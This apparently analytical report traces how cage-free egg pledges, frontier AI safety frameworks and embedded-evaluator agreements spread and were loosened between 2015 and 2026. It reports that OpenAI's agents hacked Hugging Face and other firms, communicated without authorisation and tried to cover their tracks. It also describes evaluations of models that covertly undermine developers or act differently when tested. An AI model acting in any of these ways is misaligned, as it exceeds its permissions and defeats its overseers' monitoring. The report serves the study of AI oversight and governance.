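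Cost is also a poor excuse for missing the pledges. Producing a dozen cage-free eggs cost 19 cents more than producing a dozen caged ones in 2025, but Target charged $1.70 more for them in Chicago. In Michigan, where caged eggs are illegal, it sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as its caged eggs in Chicago. Supermarkets probably earn a better margin by selling cage-free eggs as the more expensive option, and they would give that up by removing caged eggs. Several also blamed bird flu, which may have encouraged companies to make the pledges ten years earlier.

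Costco, on the other hand, announced its policy in 2015 without a deadline, and by September 2018, 89% of the eggs it sold in shells in the United States were cage-free. A deadline was neither enough to ensure that a company followed through nor necessary for one that intended to.

Rachel Dreskin of Compassion in World Farming warned in *Cage-free pledges*, just after Kroger's announcement, that ten-year goals could become lower priorities once the publicity faded. Humane League staff, commenting on *Cage-free in the US*, said they now enforce pledges with the same kinds of campaign they once used to win them. Most of this enforcement happens in private, and the group sometimes takes down its public criticism in exchange for progress reports. The speed of 2015 and 2016 is therefore a little misleading, because campaigners won each company's promise in weeks or months but then spent ten years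 trying to get the company to keep it.

### What AI developers do not share with egg buyers

Some AI campaigners cite the egg pledges as a model, but egg campaigners had hundreds of similar companies to approach. They could practise on universities and leave a stubborn company for later without losing momentum. AI campaigners can't do the same because there are only about ten frontier developers.

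Partial success was also valuable. Walmart's failure to deliver did not harm the hens that McDonald's had already moved out of cages, and a flock that is 46% cage-free is much better than one that is 13% cage-free. If one careless AI developer can cause a disaster alone, as Adler argues, having the same proportion of careful companies would do much less good.

Eggs are a standard product, and people broadly agreed on what "cage-free" meant. Inspectors can see whether a barn has cages, and the government counts the hens. A farmer could serve any buyer from the same barn, and each new order gave producers more reason to build cage-free barns. AI developers have no such common supplier of safeguards. Outside evaluators come closest, since a group that learns to test one company's models can test another's, but each developer still has to secure its own systems and decide when a model is too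 dangerous to release.

The largest difference between the egg pledges and AI safety practices is what the change costs. Few customers would choose between McDonald's and Burger King over a cent on the price of an egg, so neither company lost much by going first. An AI developer might lose a lot by delaying a model. The egg pledges do suggest that an inexpensive promise, such as a published safety policy, could spread quickly once a prominent company makes one. But many safety policies defer the expensive measures until models become more dangerous. Kroger and Target also deferred the expense when they made their pledges in 2016, and they dropped those pledges when the deadline arrived.

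## Frontier safety frameworks: how they spread after 2023 and were loosened by 2026

Frontier safety frameworks are policies like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. In a typical one, the developer promises stronger security and tighter limits on use once a model is close to being able to help a science graduate build a biological weapon. In the stricter ones, the developer also promises to stop if it can't provide these safeguards.

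By December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most published theirs about a year and a half after Anthropic. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to stop less than two and a half years after making it.

### Who published, and when

| Date | Developers | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 |
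| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 |
| Mid-2024 | Naver, Magic | About 10 |
| Early 2025, mostly February | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | About 17 |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, Magic is a small American developer of coding models, G42 is a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells to businesses. xAI replaced its draft with a finished policy in August 2025, 23 months after Anthropic published its own.

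Amodei's claim that the others followed within a few months is true of OpenAI but understates how long Google DeepMind took. Seven of the eleven followers took as long as Meta, the company Adler cited against him. The list then stopped growing, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* still listed eleven followers in early 2026, about a year after the last of them published its framework.

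### What the followers copied

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how the developer releases a model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
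| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them has the model.)

Six of the twelve include all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. xAI has six, Naver and Nvidia five, and Cohere four. Meta was slow, but its policy ended up as complete on paper as the leaders' policies.

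METR's table records whether a framework includes an element but not how strong that element is, which varies widely. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be weapon-maker with what the tools available in 2021 offered, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this makes Meta's standard easier to meet each time a rival releases a dangerous model, because Meta's model is then no longer unique.

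The followers were also selective about which dangers they covered. Nearly all included biological weapons and cyberattacks. Only six included AI that automates AI research, the danger behind the campaigns against Anthropic in late 2026, and Meta was not one of them.

The frameworks plainly share some wording. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons applied to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's applied to anyone with a "basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's to a person with "STEM education". Microsoft also grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, the scale OpenAI used in its first framework. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so it may have copied OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

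### Rivals, a template, a promise or a law

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have published a policy to match a competitor, since it did so within three months of Anthropic and the two companies compete for the same researchers. But the evidence is mixed. OpenAI said in October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, that it was already drafting something similar. The British government was also asking the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November.

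METR had also come up with the idea before any company adopted it. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it. Two companies that had heard the same pitch could have published similar policies a few months apart without either copying the other. The shared template explains why the policies look alike, but not why most of the followers waited until February 2025.

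A promise made in Seoul explains why several AI companies published safety frameworks in February 2025. At a summit there in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, which met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta published on 3 February, and Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI also published that month. A company trying to keep up with Anthropic to attract recruits or customers would have had no reason to wait for a summit. Google DeepMind published its first framework days before the Seoul summit, so it may have been preparing for the promise too.

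All twelve companies that published frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and neither is on METR's list. This pattern would be expected if signing made companies more likely to publish, but companies willing to publish were also more likely to sign. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral, IBM and Samsung, had still published nothing that METR counted, and nobody had the power to penalise them.

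The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came too late to have caused the adoptions, since all three were completed after the twelfth company had published its framework. Companies may have anticipated legislation, because the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California's legislature had passed an earlier safety bill in August of that year, though the governor vetoed it. But they published around the time of the Paris summit, not around any legislative date.

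Law matters more for what happens to the frameworks after companies adopt them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, so a large developer there can still weaken its framework but can no longer simply withdraw it. The EU code asks signatories to define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached.

Making a framework binding also gives a company a reason to put less into it. Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. Nathan Calvin objects that the compliance version has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic will write one document for the law and a different one "for real".

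The slower companies did follow the leader's example, but mostly because governments asked them to. Anthropic had published a frontier safety policy without obvious harm to its business, which made it easy for ministers to request the same from others. Karnofsky has similarly observed that it is much easier for legislation to require what developers already do than what none of them do yet. Campaigners who win a commitment from a leading company may therefore do better to press a government to seek it from rivals than to wait for those rivals to copy it.

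### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A developer that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. METR's first post on safety frameworks, in 2023, therefore advised companies to include an exception. A developer could continue if it had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation, and thought its rivals' models were unacceptably dangerous. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

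A term that makes a safeguard depend on what rivals do is a competitor clause. Anthropic put one in a footnote from the start, and such clauses grew broader with each revision:

| Date | Developer | When the developer may hold back a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | When another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
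| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | When other developers do not adopt similar protections |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | When a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | By default, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |

OpenAI said that before lowering a requirement it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its 2024 footnote, Anthropic promised to press the American government for regulation if it ever relied on the clause.

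Few people noticed the footnotes. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, giving their own views rather than the Centre's, say that many readers thought Anthropic's promise to pause was binding and that the company failed to correct them.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The new version removed language that had amounted to a commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also divided the safeguards into those Anthropic would maintain regardless of what anyone else did and those it recommended to the whole industry.

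Anthropic put its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons on the first list. The second list, of recommendations, included security strong enough to stop a government's hackers from stealing model weights, which the RAND Corporation calls Security Level 4. Anthropic would try to promote these recommendations by example and lobbying but would not follow them alone.

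Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). So the company removed an expensive obligation just as it was about to fall due, as Kroger and Target did with their egg pledges. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it since February 2025, which makes it unlikely that this one model prompted the change.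 But he also says that Anthropic's leaders thought they might well reach the next costly thresholds within two years, so the approaching obligation was the reason either way.

Anthropic promised three things in return. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models, including powerful ones that it used only internally. It would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade itself against them in public. And it would make certain commitments that depended on its competitors, set out most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

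- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
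- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if rivals do more. The two rules would often lead to the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When Anthropic is unsure, the old rule required it to stop, while the new one lets it carry on. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are, so Anthropic will usually be unsure.

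The first commitment would probably not hold Anthropic back for long. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a rival could end the delay by catching up.

The other two commitments are more relevant to campaigners who favour starting with laggards. One careless developer near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the second, so persuading that developer to improve could bind Anthropic as well. The third is a written promise to match competitors' safeguards, and leading developers rarely promise in advance to copy laggards. In principle, an inexpensive safeguard that campaigners won from xAI or Meta would spread to Anthropic, provided it was better than what Anthropic already had.

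### The case for the change, and the case against

Anthropic's public explanation was that developers share a problem none can solve alone. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, but added that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, it also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

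Karnofsky's defence goes further, since he thinks the promise to pause was a mistake. He says he meant such policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, not to bring about a voluntary pause.

He judges them by whether they did that. The old policy did make Anthropic much better at preventing people from tricking its models into helping with biological weapons, because staff across the company knew it was a public goal. The next level of the policy did not have that effect. It seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either make desperate bets to meet the requirement or keep improving security gradually and hope the deadline did not arrive.

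Declaring a model dangerous would have damaged the company so much that everyone was under great pressure to find that the model wasn't dangerous. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. Williams and Freund accept this point, which is a strong one because a company is less likely to admit that a model is dangerous if its own promise means the admission will hurt it.

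Karnofsky argues against pausing alone because a company can be in what he calls a grey zone, where it can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of misuse for weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused as soon as it could no longer show the risk was low would have no such evidence to show others, and he expects it would look deluded while its rivals raised more money.

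Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. They also think the Risk Reports are a real advance, because no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions about internal models in a structured way. Yet they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that the danger is high and going ahead anyway causes much less scandal than breaking a promise to pause, which would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators.

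They suggest promises Anthropic could still have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above some level of capability. The company's argument about rivals explains why it won't pause for years by itself, but it applies less to a board vote, which would be almost no burden and give no rival an advantage.

Others thought the revision damaged trust. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises, and that the new document is a plan, not a set of commitments. Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes, though Karnofsky says this is hardly true in practice, since his own revision took a year. But a revision that takes a year inside the company can still surprise outsiders.

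Campaigners who press a leader first therefore have reason to ask for changes that take effect immediately. Karnofsky no longer expects companies to compete on their written policies. He now expects committed staff at some companies to do good work and rivals to match the visible parts of it.

### One company's example or the same pressures

In July 2026, the AI Safety Index counted Anthropic among four companies that had gone back on promises to pause. If each had loosened its promise because another had, this would be a case of weaker safety practices spreading from one company to the next.

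Anthropic's version 3.0 probably did not start the loosening, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both tied safeguards to their rivals' conduct by April 2025, ten months earlier. Karnofsky started pushing for his version in February 2025, the same month Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively. The three companies seem to have reached much the same position within a few weeks of each other, though Anthropic took a year longer to publish it.

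The loosening looks more like a shared response to the same conditions than like companies copying one another. Models were getting closer to the thresholds, so the promises made in 2023 would soon become harder to keep, and the American government had lost interest in requiring every developer to keep them. Anthropic's statement that no rival had yet forced it to loosen its commitments supports this reading. It was preparing for a race in which others cut corners, not copying a company that already had.

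Some copying probably happened anyway. METR's advice on ways out of commitments had been public since 2023, and Anthropic's broader footnote came four months before Google DeepMind's version and six months before OpenAI's. Anthropic's later division between its own plans and industry-wide recommendations also resembles Google DeepMind's wording. None of these companies said it was following another, but few companies would say so.

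Competitor clauses, which let a company drop a safeguard if its rivals do, could still make the next loosening spread, even if each company adopted its clause independently. Suppose a developer will keep an expensive safeguard only while all five of its rivals keep theirs, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five keep it is only 59%, and with nine rivals it falls to 39%. Once one company drops the safeguard, the others can follow without breaking their commitments, so the group could abandon a safeguard that every member would have preferred to keep.

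Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that a rival could cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken its own while skipping the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Karnofsky would like rivals to copy version 3.0 in full. There is some sign of this, as Mowshowitz has praised risk reports from OpenAI and occasionally Google as well as Anthropic's. It isn't clear how much credit Anthropic deserves for its rivals' reports, because SB 53 also requires developers to report on catastrophic risks.

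### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but never restored the promise to pause. In April it said explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

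In July it clarified what counts as a "highly capable" model, and so when the commitments about competitors apply. One way to qualify is for AI to double the pace of progress. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (three times the hardware and three times the efficiency), a doubled pace means 81 times, or two years' growth in one. Anthropic decided that it would not count a case in which AI speeds research up dramatically but other things slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. That is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration. It also means that AI could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before the company owes anyone a delay. (The other way to qualify is for a model to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.)

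In the same revision, Anthropic reduced the guaranteed audience for an unredacted Risk Report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 staff, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

On 19 October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met one of the Roadmap's goals, building an automated system to find weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where a public contest had taken weeks or months. This fits Karnofsky's belief that companies work harder towards goals they can reach, but Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. The Roadmap also promised a new policy on the pace of research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan.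 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company is moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

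The delay does not fully support either side of the argument over version 3.0. Critics feared that without the old promise Anthropic would not stop for anything, but nine months later it chose to slow down. Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like this one would make any frontier company slow down much by itself, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards legislation he wants, not as something the policy required. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Six weeks is still a small part of the years that Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have lost under the old promise.

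In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He concedes that his own strategy, a race to the top, works best when the careful company is ahead, but that a careful company that stays ahead also speeds up everyone else.

He also wants the law to make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model significantly more powerful than the last to build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

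## Embedded evaluators: a pledge matched in autumn 2026

Safety frameworks took about 17 months to reach most of the companies that adopted them. In September 2026, it took little more than a day for the heads of four other companies to back Anthropic's call to embed outside evaluators. Agreeing on terms then took Anthropic a month and OpenAI two, and OpenAI's evaluators got much less than Anthropic gave METR.

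### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing just before a model's release, without seeing how the company had trained the model or was using it internally. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, explains what this misses in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether anyone monitors the model. And a model may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently.

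Evaluators also had little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, evaluators often need 20 business days or more.

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies including the software firm Hugging Face, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look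 independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

### The pledge, the replies and the open letter

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to give "employee-like access" to outside teams that could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Musk responded on X about an hour after Amodei posted there, Altman after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded the next day. (These times come from the posts' identification numbers, which encode when each was sent.) Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same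 as Anthropic.

Within days, Musk also proposed that rival companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and the motive to find faults, but no company is likely to give a competitor the same access to its secrets that an employee has.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an industry group for evaluators. The signatories welcomed the five executives' posts and set out what would make embedded evaluation credible:

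- The evaluator does no other significant business with the company, and its pay does not depend on what it finds.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons.
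- The company cannot retaliate against unflattering findings, whether by suing or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' sensitive data is involved.

Some signatories stood to gain because they run organisations that would do the evaluating, though others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, do not. Whatever the signatories' interests, the letter gave outsiders a more exact standard than "employee-like" for judging the contracts.

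Three days later, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. On 22 September OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing it early helps attackers, but it makes less sense if the finding is that the company broke its own rules.

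### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

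Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and that its requirements for outside assessment are broad. A company could probably meet them by hiring an auditor to review its safety procedures, without letting evaluators work in its offices or use its systems. Apollo warned a day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that even embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

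### What Anthropic and OpenAI signed

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| | Open letter's minimum | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
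| Access promised in September | Equal to highly privileged staff | Employee-like | Employee-like |
| Access agreed | – | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and documents, which differ by assessor |
| Talking to staff | Candid and one to one | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
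| Independence | No other significant business with the company | Anthropic chose METR but cannot veto its findings | OpenAI chose all four, and approves each Transluce employee who takes part |
| Funding | No pay that depends on findings | METR gets some free computing from AI companies and says it takes no other payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Publishing | Only brief, narrow redactions | No approval needed; METR may dispute redactions in public | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for broader redactions |
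| Number of evaluators | Several | One at this level, with six staff | Four, with six staff from Apollo |

Anthropic came much closer to the letter on access and publishing. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that the company compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, does not choose its inspectors.

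Anthropic gave these terms only to METR. The company is setting up three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. NPR had reported that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would also have employee-like access, under a deal Anthropic announced in mid-September. By October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early and more limited. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses, the kind of commercial tie the letter's signatories wanted to rule out.

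OpenAI did better on the number of evaluators. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct faults, and publish some of what it learns.

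Two of the restrictions could matter a lot. If an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and evaluators wanted to be inside the companies largely because of such models. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see it.

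### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he argues the terms do not meet Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI said the agreements fulfil the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention the promise. This looks to him like a retreat to a much weaker commitment, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot leads to something better. He also says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

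Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging its safety claims. OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

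Mowshowitz is right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and gains nothing by understating it. OpenAI's point about standards is weak, because by November it had the open letter, AEF-1 and Anthropic's month-old terms with METR to work from. OpenAI's claim that the access will grow is easier to believe. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

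METR's experience is the most informative because it negotiated with both companies. In October it proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found that OpenAI had conceded, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. So METR did not get the same terms from OpenAI that it had won at Anthropic a month earlier.

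Evaluators have little leverage in these negotiations. Transluce's chief executive signed the open letter, and Apollo had called employee-equivalent access necessary in September, yet both organizations accepted less in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may learn nothing about the company, but accepting them makes it easier for the next company to offer the same.

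### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still finalising these contracts, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI told him the reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual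 property, which he denied. The three wrote to the company's safety leadership on 8 October. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement the next day, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of policy on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the company remained committed to embedding assessors.

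Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. If nobody had clearly defined what Korbak could tell METR, he and OpenAI may be describing the same conduct, which he considers doing his job and OpenAI calls mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would drop METR, but it did not. The three also warned, however, that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues. This could damage an evaluation more than a missing document would, because employees who fear for their jobs will say little, even to an evaluator who works in the same office. A list of approved employees might reassure the people on it, but it would let OpenAI decide whom the evaluators hear from.

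### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four large American developers committed themselves to different degrees in September:

| Company | Chief executive's post among the five the letter welcomed | Signed the White House accord | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes (Hassabis, of Google DeepMind) | Yes | Gave METR access to internal models early in 2026; discussed a standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI |
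| Microsoft | Yes (Nadella) | Not among the signatories | – |
| Meta | No | Yes | Gave METR access to internal models early in 2026 |
| xAI | Yes (Musk) | Yes | Musk proposed that rivals test each other's models |

Google and Meta already had some experience with outside evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot covered one month, and METR did not have the same access as employees, but it shows that Meta could let evaluators see unreleased models without any pledge from Amodei.

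Meta is also the best test of the accord's influence, because it promised to use outside evaluators without having joined the exchange on 12 and 13 September. If it later embeds them, the accord will deserve more of the credit than it does at Anthropic or OpenAI. When Meta, Google or xAI negotiates with an evaluator, it can copy either Anthropic's terms or OpenAI's, and its lawyers will presumably prefer OpenAI's.

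### Rivals, scandal, staff and the White House

Altman's promise is a strong case of competitive matching, since he made it within hours of Amodei's pledge and said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic. Wider interest in outside evaluation predates that pledge. METR's pilot ran from mid-February to mid-March, and Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks about a standards body to an essay that Hassabis published in July. But Amodei's pledge probably led OpenAI to promise evaluators the access an employee has, rather than occasional visits.

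Scandal gave both companies a reason to act, and OpenAI's was stronger. If scandal alone explained the pledges, OpenAI should have been the first to offer employee-like access. Instead, it let investigators in for six days and promised more only after Anthropic had. The scandal may still explain why OpenAI did not quietly drop its promise. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents in the week the company announced the assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI was already finalising contracts in early October, so the lawsuit came too late to have caused the agreements.

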